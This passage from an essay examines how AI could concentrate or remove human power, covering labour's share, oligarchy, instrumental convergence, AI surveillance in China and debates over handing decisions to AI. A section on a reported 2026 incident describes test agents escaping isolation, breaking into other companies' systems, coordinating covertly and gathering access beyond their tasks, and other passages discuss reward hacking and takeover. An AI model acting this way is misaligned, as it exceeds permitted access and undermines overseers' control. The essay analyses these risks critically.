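People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people get more of their influence from the fact that institutions need their work. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because the customer can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for work about 60 percent.

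Competition could remove this need for people. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers can act sooner than one that waits for a manager's approval, so careful companies may lose business to careless ones. Employers must also provide minimum wages and safe workplaces for people but not for software. And if students expect machines to take a job, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to buy the machines.

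Automation would weaken the state's dependence on taxpayers and soldiers, which *The Intelligence Curse* also describes. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems draft and interpret statutes, the law could become so complex that citizens can't use or criticise it without an AI system's help.

Their less familiar argument, about culture, is that harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its followers. In a milder outcome, human culture would resemble that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them.

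A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Even a successful correction can create a new dependence. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on the companies, but they do depend on a state that no longer needs them. They would be in much the same position as the claimants who are subject to the benefits official's power.

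Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose influence. In a relative loss, people may grow richer while deciding less and less. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the absolute loss could end in human extinction. The extinction claim is the least supported part of their argument, because it requires that nobody who still has power uses it to keep people fed.

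### What would count as evidence?

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Governments neglect groups whose work and taxes they stop needing | Governments keep serving such groups, as many now serve pensioners |
| Competition rewards replacing people | Organisations that drop human approval outgrow those that keep it | Lawsuits, insurers or customers make unsupervised AI more expensive |
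| People lose economic influence | Pay falls as a share of income, and AI makes more of the large spending decisions | Displaced workers find other well-paid work |
| People lose political and cultural influence | Election results change policy less, and AI produces most of what people read and watch | Voters still get policies that AI companies oppose, and audiences still decide what spreads |
| The losses feed one another | AI profits buy weaker rules, which then raise profits | Governments restrain the companies more as they grow |

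Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, including AI's share of the economy and the complexity of legislation. They admit that nobody has an external standard for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

Labour's share, the part of national income that people receive for working, is the best measured of these quantities, but the evidence on it is unclear. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable for over a century, while *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes labour's share as declining across industrialised countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the share going to owners came from housing and higher mark-ups rather than from productive machines. A fall in labour's share would therefore support the argument only if automation had caused it,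 rather than housing or mark-ups. The same paper describes recent evidence on whether AI is displacing workers as mixed.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep advancing while society changes around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout such accounts. But mass unemployment might bring down a government or lead to a ban on some kinds of automation, and either could interrupt the process.

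### When income follows ownership

Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, such as company shares, buildings and machines. Ownership is far more unequal than pay. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent of Americans held 50.2 percent of company shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held 1.1 percent, according to Federal Reserve figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026).

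Suppose a country of 100 people has a total income of $10 million a year. Labour's share is 60 percent, everyone earns the same wage, and people own capital in the proportions just given. Each person earns $60,000 from work. The richest person also receives about half of the $4 million that goes to capital, for a total of about $2.07 million. The 50 poorest people split $44,000 of the capital income, so each receives $60,880 in total.

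If labour's share then falls to 20 percent while total income stays the same, wages drop to $20,000. The richest person's income rises to about $4.04 million, while each of the 50 poorest receives $21,760. The richest person now has 185 times the income of one of the poorest, up from 34 times.

If AI also made the economy 2.8 times larger, the poorest would be back where they started, and the richest person would have over $11 million. Nobody would be poorer, but influence often depends on relative wealth. A worker whose pay holds steady can still buy food, but is less able to match the owner's political donations or outbid the owner for a newspaper.

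The example is exaggerated in one respect, because Americans own homes more equally than they own shares. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel consider shares the better guide to the future, because family homes don't help run AI.

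### Would labour's share fall that far?

Until now, returns on wealth have tended to fall as wealth grew. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated hammers, each one earned less and workers became more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue that robots able to do all human work would end this pattern, because owners would no longer need workers to use their tools. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and the rich would pull further ahead by saving more and finding better investments.

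*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the path to that point. In the model, production needs physical equipment and instructions for using it, and either people or AI can supply the instructions. If AI remains a tool, or does only some of the essential tasks by itself, the income going to AI rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. The tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, and pay for them rises. Labour's share of income falls to zero only when AI can do every essential task. Even then, most income goes to the owners of chips and robots rather than the owners of AI software, because hardware is harder to copy.

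Growiec and colleagues leave out the details of markets and people's preferences. They also assume that pay roughly follows contribution to output, and that without new policy, ownership of each kind of property stays as unequal as it is now. The model therefore predicts the direction of change but not its speed. By its logic, a fall to 20 percent would probably be a stage on the way to full automation, or a temporary low if people still did some essential work.

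In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share will disappear. He explains that capital's share can rise a long way and then stop. For that share to approach 100 percent, capital would have to either replace people perfectly at everything or keep earning enough to attract new investment no matter how much capital already existed. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because chips soon become obsolete and investors have to recover that loss. Albrecht still thinks a capital share of 60, 70 or even 80 percent is possible, so the example doesn't depend on the extreme case he disputes.

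*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell, but would also increase inequality.

### An oligarchy that holds elections

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's coup study, also wrote the profile of extreme power concentration for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. She expects several processes to work together. Automation would make most people's work less valuable, the owners of the best AI would grow rich enough to influence or bypass governments, and the public would find it harder to learn what was happening in time to resist.

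In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can confiscate, which gives even poor people some leverage. The need for workers also limits the rich. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more workers has to find, persuade and manage them, and some will refuse. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power instead. This would make it much faster to turn money into the ability to get things done, which could then bring in more money.

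In this future, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who suit the companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. A handful of owners decide foreign policy and investment among themselves.

The profile gives a more detailed story about a fictional company, Apex. In 2032 the president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. A government council relies on Apex's AI for economic forecasts, which predict collapse if the merger doesn't go through. Voters ask their AI advisers, most of which come from one of the two companies, and are told that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

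The weakest part of the story is its assumption that every important source of advice leans the same way. The merger would benefit both companies, which explains why neither one's AI objects, but an independent adviser could have warned the public. Hadshar says the bias might be deliberate or might arise because nobody thought about how training would affect the advice. Power would concentrate without anyone seeking it only if the bias were accidental. The profile calls interference with public knowledge the least studied of the three processes.

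The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz raises a similar worry without assuming superhuman AI. A company with the best technology can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and Kurz (2024) argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* that rivals eventually find it better to cooperate with it than to fight it. One or a few companies come to dominate each sector, and their economic power becomes political power. His 2026 book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* proposes policies to restrain monopolies while promoting innovation, according to its Penguin Random House page.

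History supports only part of this. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The government also sued US Steel and lost, yet the company's share of American steel fell from about two thirds in 1901 to about a third by the Second World War, mostly because competitors grew faster. Dominant companies can therefore decline with or without a court order. But Kurz claims that market power itself is permanent, which could be true even if different companies held it in turn.

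AI companies may also gain influence that Standard Oil lacked. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the UN economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that when hospitals, banks and public offices all rely on a few companies' models, those companies' choices about design and access begin to work like regulations. Fortunato says whether this undermines democracy depends on how governments manage the change.

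### Didn't earlier machines make workers richer and freer?

Karl Marx also predicted that machines would push down wages and concentrate power. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever* that wages are now far higher than in Marx's time and political power is more widely spread. Markets created jobs nobody had foreseen, and democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib think people who worry about gradual disempowerment make Marx's mistake of extending a trend without allowing for how institutions will respond.

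This is a strong argument against the view that decline is inevitable, but the response took a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker grew by almost half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only about an eighth. Machines also needed operators throughout this history. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier inventions automated narrow tasks and people could move into more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too.

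The spread of the vote fits both accounts. Britain extended it to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, as one would expect if states reward the people they need. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such emergency. Moral argument and campaigning can win rights that economic need doesn't explain, though no country has tested whether they can protect those rights once most people's work has lost its value.

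### Can voters tax the owners?

Even if people lose their jobs, they will keep "the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI", as *How to Count AIs* (2026) puts it. They could use that power to tax capital and share the money. In the 100-person country, after labour's share had fallen, a 50 percent tax on capital income would raise $4 million. Divided equally, that is $40,000 each, which would bring the poorest people back to the $60,880 they had before.

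The tax might be difficult to collect because owners can move capital abroad, so Growiec and colleagues expect that such taxes will often need international cooperation. Albrecht adds that as long as production needs workers, taxing capital discourages investment, which lowers wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) offers a more optimistic view. It uses a model to design transfers, some of them from monopoly profits, that share the gains without reducing growth.

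But equal incomes would not mean equal power. Growiec and colleagues compare a basic income paid from capital taxes with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in capital that they can't sell. Both could produce the same incomes, but with a basic income, a few people would still own the machines and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. If payments grew by 2 percent a year and profits by 10 percent, the ratio of payments to profits would fall to about a fifth of its original level in 20 years. Stakes in capital would grow with profits and be harder to cut unnoticed.

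Money may not settle the political conflict either. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties. Still, taxation is the best answer to the economic part of the argument, provided voters act while governments still need them or elections still decide who governs.

### What if people want to hand over decisions?

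Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI may be good. People are often selfish and incompetent. A well-aligned AI might give them more control over their lives, as a good lawyer does, so refusing its help could be a serious mistake.

Delegating work to AI need not lead to domination if people set the terms and can realistically reverse the decision. Reversing it becomes harder once nobody has trained for the work and any company that takes the work back from AI will lose to its rivals. One generation could then freely choose to delegate and leave the next unable to undo that choice.

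### Do all humans lose power, or all but a few?

Hadshar describes an oligarchy in which most people lose influence and a few gain it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make the larger claim that all of humanity could lose influence, including owners and presidents.

Davidson finds the first claim much more convincing. Even if nobody earns wages, humans will still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. They would also remain the main customers for the culture AI produces. The leaders of the United States, China and a few companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on limits. Davidson guesses that if researchers solve alignment, a loss of power by all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few.

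Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital at the start doesn't guarantee keeping control. They also expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. But the aristocrats lost power to other people. For every human to lose power, the new owners would also have to lose control of their machines, and neither wage cuts nor unequal shareholdings would cause that.

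People who own no capital could be equally poor whether other people or AI systems control the machines. The model by Growiec and colleagues uses a single term for capital whose profits never reach a country's own people, whether foreigners or AI systems control it. But if people own the machines, a law could still require them to share the profits.

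## Does the danger come from the machine or from the people who control it?

A law that makes owners share the profits from their machines is useful only if the machines still obey their owners. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) gives one reason to expect that they will. It argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads people to want to dominate others.

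### Intelligence and the desire to dominate

In a TIME interview with Billy Perrigo, LeCun explained why he had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous". He said people wrongly assume that an intelligent system must want to take control. "The desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all," he said, offering himself as an example of a good problem-solver with no wish to be anyone's boss. In his view, humans have this drive because they evolved in hierarchical groups, while orangutans lack it because they are not social animals and would have no use for it. He argued that humans set AI systems' goals, so a system would want to dominate only if somebody built in that desire. He thought doing so would be stupid and that nobody would buy the result.

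He is right that the assumption is a mistake, because skill at chess or chemistry doesn't come with an urge to rule, and robots in films are poor evidence about real machines. 박 reported that he went further in Seoul in October 2026, calling an AI takeover science fiction and saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. But the argument about evolution rules out only one motive for seeking power. People could give a machine that motive themselves, or a machine could seek power because it needed power to achieve some other goal.

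### People who want power

Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power, and asked what would happen if one of them programmed that goal into an AI system. LeCun answered, "It's my good AI against your bad AI," and said smarter, well-behaved systems would defeat the bad one, much as police and armies deal with violent people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere and still have a police force. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

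His answer works for criminals, because a gang with a capable AI system would face a state with many more computers and probably a better system. It fails when the person seeking domination runs the state or owns the best AI, because then the police have the bad AI and nobody stronger can stop them. Perrigo's objection therefore doesn't refute LeCun's claim about intelligence, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, since a machine with no ambition of its own can still serve an ambitious president very well.

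LeCun also worries about powerful people. He told Forlini that he had no fear of extinction. In the same interview, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he said he takes more seriously the danger that large technology companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

### Why power is useful for most goals

The other reply to LeCun is that the danger can arise without a power-hungry person. Money, information, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may try to acquire them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. LeCun's orangutans illustrate it. They have lost much of their forest in Borneo and Sumatra to palm-oil growers, who wanted the land and had no desire to dominate orangutans.

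A simple example shows why the argument applies to so many goals. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90 percent chance that its favourite requires staying on, even though survival is not part of the goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021.

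But developers choose goals deliberately, and they train systems to accept correction. A system that cared enough about obeying people would rather be switched off than resist them. Seeking power also takes effort and risks a fight, and a system that has to book a flight gains nothing from capturing a data centre. The argument that AI systems would seek power is most worrying for capable systems with ambitious, open-ended goals, and even for those it implies only a tendency to seek power, not that they will take over.

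LeCun would say that this is why people should set the goals carefully. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that they can. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he said that developers grow modern AI rather than build it. Nobody knows quite why a trained system can hold a conversation, and if it threatens a reporter, its makers can't find a faulty line of code and correct it. Soares also believes that superintelligence would most likely kill everyone, but his point about training supports only a much weaker claim. That point is still hard to dismiss, because LeCun himself says that designing objectives is an unsolved problem. LeCun's statement that "we set their goals" fits the systems he hopes to build better than the ones companies now sell.

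### What the Hugging Face incident adds

An incident in July 2026 provided a real example for the argument about useful power. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in computing environments it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. They took "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

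Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. Many kept going after they had the answer they needed because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. The additional work did not raise their scores. A few refused to take part, and one called the others' behaviour "clearly unethical".

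Nobody had given these agents a goal of gaining power. They sought access to other computers because it seemed useful for passing a test, a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. LeCun's reading, that the agents did what people had asked of them, is correct about their aim but not their methods, which OpenAI described as misaligned with the assigned tasks. His reading also supports the other side more than his own, because if an ordinary aim was enough to lead agents into another company's systems, they didn't need a desire to dominate.

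Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees the incident as a warning of an AI takeover. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. A president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. He blames training that rewards high scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

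In September, Paul Christiano estimated a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the lectures, he said the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but stressed that any such figure is a personal opinion. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he described the harms from incidents so far as "very small-scale", but said similar behaviour by much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

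Breakthrough Journal published a sceptical reading by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and who say they have no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then turned off its usual safeguards and gave them impossible tasks and nearly unlimited computing power in a poorly secured enclosure. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards.

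OpenAI's later tests support the sceptics on the safeguards. The models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. But whether an agent wants to break into a company matters less than the sceptics suggest, since the damage is the same if it does so because training rewarded similar tricks. The test-flight comparison is also weaker than it looks, because these prototypes left the test range and entered somebody else's property.

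Christiano also claims a little too much. The two missing steps are most of the difference between a takeover and a break-in, and the incident can't show how likely agents are to take them. It does show that agents can coordinate without permission and seek access beyond their task, both of which a takeover would require.

### Accident, domination or both?

If AI systems took control against their makers' wishes, it would be an accident, because nobody intended it, and also the start of domination, because people would then live under a power they could not control. Christiano calls a takeover the end of human sovereignty and self-determination, and he also told his audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

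Accidents and domination can also occur separately. The Hugging Face incident was an accident without domination, because OpenAI could still stop the tests. A dictator's surveillance network that worked perfectly would be domination without an accident, and so would a decision by voters to put an AI system permanently in charge.

An accident that ends in domination is harder to correct than a plane crash. *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* points out that a crashed plane just sits there, and that even spreading nuclear contamination isn't trying to stop anyone from cleaning it up. AI systems that went wrong in the way the talk warns about would work against the people trying to repair them.

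### The trouble with obedience

If every AI system did exactly what its controller wanted, it would help a tyrant watch dissidents as well as it would help a doctor cure patients. A Breakthrough Journal article calls misalignment an incoherent idea for a related reason. People apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores the limits of its task and hacks a website. The article adds that there is no single human will for a machine to be aligned with, since armies are building AI weapons expressly to kill people.

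The complaint identifies a real conflict, because training a model to obey more closely makes it less likely to defy its user but also makes a user's terrible order more likely to succeed. Still, "incoherent" is too strong, since it is clear enough what it means for a machine to defy its user, or for the user to want something terrible.

Making AI systems easier to control could lower the total danger or raise it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems escape control and, independently, a 5 percent chance that the people in charge use them to seize power. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. If better engineering cuts the chance of escape to 1 percent, the total falls to about 6 percent, and most of what remains comes from people. But more reliable systems might also embolden someone who had held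 back from seizing power for fear of losing control of them. If the chance of a seizure rose to 15 percent, the total would be about 16 percent, slightly higher than at the start.

Machines that can refuse terrible orders would help, but the ability to refuse is also a form of power. When one soldier refuses to fire, an army loses the use of one rifle, but if a single model ran every unit, its refusal would disable the whole army. If a company can rewrite the conditions for refusal, as AI companies do in their published rules for model behaviour, the company holds the veto. If nobody can rewrite them, the machine holds the veto and people can't correct its mistakes.

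Still, the power to refuse is much smaller than the power to command. A machine that can only refuse cannot tax, imprison or conquer anyone, and people who object to its refusal can do the job themselves, as long as they still know how. A limited ability to refuse therefore looks safer than perfect obedience to one person. It becomes dangerous when people depend on the machine so completely that its refusal can be used as a threat.

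### Would a kind superintelligence be a master?

Some researchers hope that AI will care about people even if it holds great power over them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, drawing on Pettit's account of domination as exposure to power that one cannot control. On this account, a pet whose kind owner lets it roam the house is still dominated, because the owner can withdraw that freedom at any time.

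One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only in their own interests. Sparrow answers that this describes a benevolent dictator, and that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can resist it. A possible reply is that the AI could act like a civil service, carrying out decisions that people had debated and made for themselves. Sparrow sees some merit in this but thinks it fails for a superintelligence. Citizens can hold a government to its promises because they can ultimately overthrow it, but a superintelligence, on the usual assumptions about its abilities, could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

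Sparrow argues that even if an AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm people, it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas. To be free, people would need the AI to be unable to act against them at all. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be risky, since people would be stuck with the machine's first understanding of their interests. They would also have good reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

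Sparrow concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that in some circumstances people might be right to accept life as pets, but says they should see that prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

Sparrow's argument is convincing about a single machine that nobody could overrule, but it does less to show that such a machine would be worse than the alternatives. Many people already live under uncontrolled human power, and a prisoner of a cruel regime might gladly exchange that regime for a kind machine. Sparrow can reply that the prisoner would be treated better but still not be free. That is true, but people reasonably care about cruelty as well as freedom, and someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference, as Carter and Kramer do, would say the prisoner had also become much freer.

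The phrase "could if it wanted to" may also be too broad. Any country's army could overthrow its government if all the soldiers wanted to, yet soldiers under divided command and loyal to a constitution don't make every citizen a slave. Several AI systems that reliably exposed one another's misconduct might give people similar protection, which would weaken Sparrow's case. But if the systems colluded, they would amount to the single master he describes. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to work together.

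### The dispute over handing over decisions

In late November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel over this question. The news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. Axios cited people familiar with internal discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Critics told Axios that this could gradually erode human free will. Anthropic disputed the account. Its spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

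Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". In a post on X, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency, and that this case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". His position is close to Sparrow's, since it rejects rule by AI however well the AI might rule. Amodei distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he is often happy to see AI do from start to finish.

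The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei's post did not address two of his earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn things over to AI, and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders who give humans orders. Neither remark proves the charge, because someone can want AI to handle a dangerous task without wanting it to govern, and can predict that AI will lead without recommending it. The AI commentator thezvi, who is often critical of AI companies' plans, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts the company had fully approved.

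Amodei's rivals have also spoken against handing control to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all "agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. But Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people. Amodei complained that some chief executives say AI should be just a tool but do nothing different in their own products.

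The line between governing and doing a task is clear for a self-driving car but less clear elsewhere. Software that decides disability claims both does a task for the ministry and governs the claimant. The hardest case is AI that builds other AI. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. Writing code is a task, but people who stop understanding how their systems are made will find it hard to control them. Amodei accepts that this work may need limits, and says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

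As with other delegated work, the size of a task given to AI matters less than whether people could take it back. A country could not take back control of its courts, army and power stations if they all ran on AI systems that its people no longer understood, even if it had handed over each job separately and for good reasons.

Thezvi doubts that any company has a plan to avoid that outcome. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Sparrow's argument leads to the same conclusion. Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control, proposes using well-aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. According to thezvi, Barak thinks the current path won't achieve this and that progress would need a speed limit, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November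 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi reports that Christiano also wants to slow down but fears that the most powerful systems would leak or be stolen during the delay. A pause meant to keep the machines under control could then give control of them to whoever stole them.

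## What has AI already done for those who seek political control?

For about a decade, several governments have used AI that recognises faces, reads messages or ranks people by how dangerous they seem, though none has a superintelligence or an automated army. Rulers want such systems partly because watching people used to take so many staff. Near the end of the East German regime, its political police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants (Lionel Page, *AI and democracy*, 2026). Software can now do some of that work. Russia's Oculus project automatically detects forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026).

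It is harder to find out whether such systems actually keep people from protesting. The best evidence comes from China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from companies that make facial recognition, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

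The study found that unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a city and its surrounding area rose by one standard deviation (a unit based on how much places and periods usually differ), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and they fell back after that quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of them desk jobs.

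A fast-growing city might have more protests and also spend more on technology, without one causing the other. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather but doesn't depend on police budgets. Weather alone predicted little, because on most days nobody is planning to protest, but it mattered on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China. The researchers therefore used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Police bought more facial recognition after this weather-driven unrest too, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

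The effect of the purchases was harder to measure because police buy AI where protests are common, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest led to a smaller increase in incidents where police had already bought more facial recognition. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from 20 extra incidents to 15. The effect fell by about half where police had built up both AI and cameras, but cameras alone made no measurable difference.

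The weather is random, but police forces choose how much AI to buy, and those that buy a lot may also prevent protests in other ways. The researchers tested several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no reliable effect on unrest, so the result is unlikely to arise just because governments that like technology have calmer cities. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion didn't explain the result either. These tests make a hidden cause less likely but can't rule one out. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

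The study counts reported incidents, so it can't show whether people became more content or more afraid. It also doesn't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, some of them for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The state's spending on political control led to better technology that helped it control people, although economists have often expected autocracy to stifle innovation.

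### If surveillance works, why do people still protest?

Recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, anger at Covid lockdowns grew into protests in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. Carrozza and colleagues argue that cameras can make organising more dangerous but can't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land.

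The rising number of protests is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, which estimates how much unrest there would have been with less AI. Facial recognition could have prevented many protests while grievances grew fast enough to cause even more. But the increase does show that the technology has not given the Chinese state anything like complete control.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give a mathematical reason to expect such limits. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 people flagged is a threat. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they waste their time and anger people who had been loyal. If they make the system less sensitive, they miss real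 opponents. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't remove this dilemma. That claim is too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag only about one innocent person in the example. They are more convincing when they distinguish predicting who will become a dissident, which AI does badly, from identifying someone whose picture the police already have, which it does well. Police who use facial recognition to find people who attended a protest only need to identify them, which is easier.

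Their account of Iran shows another limit. The government installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but women kept defying it, and the cameras didn't stop huge crowds from filling the streets in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. It still needed people willing to shoot, and only a much more automated force would end that dependence.

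### What happens when governments import surveillance?

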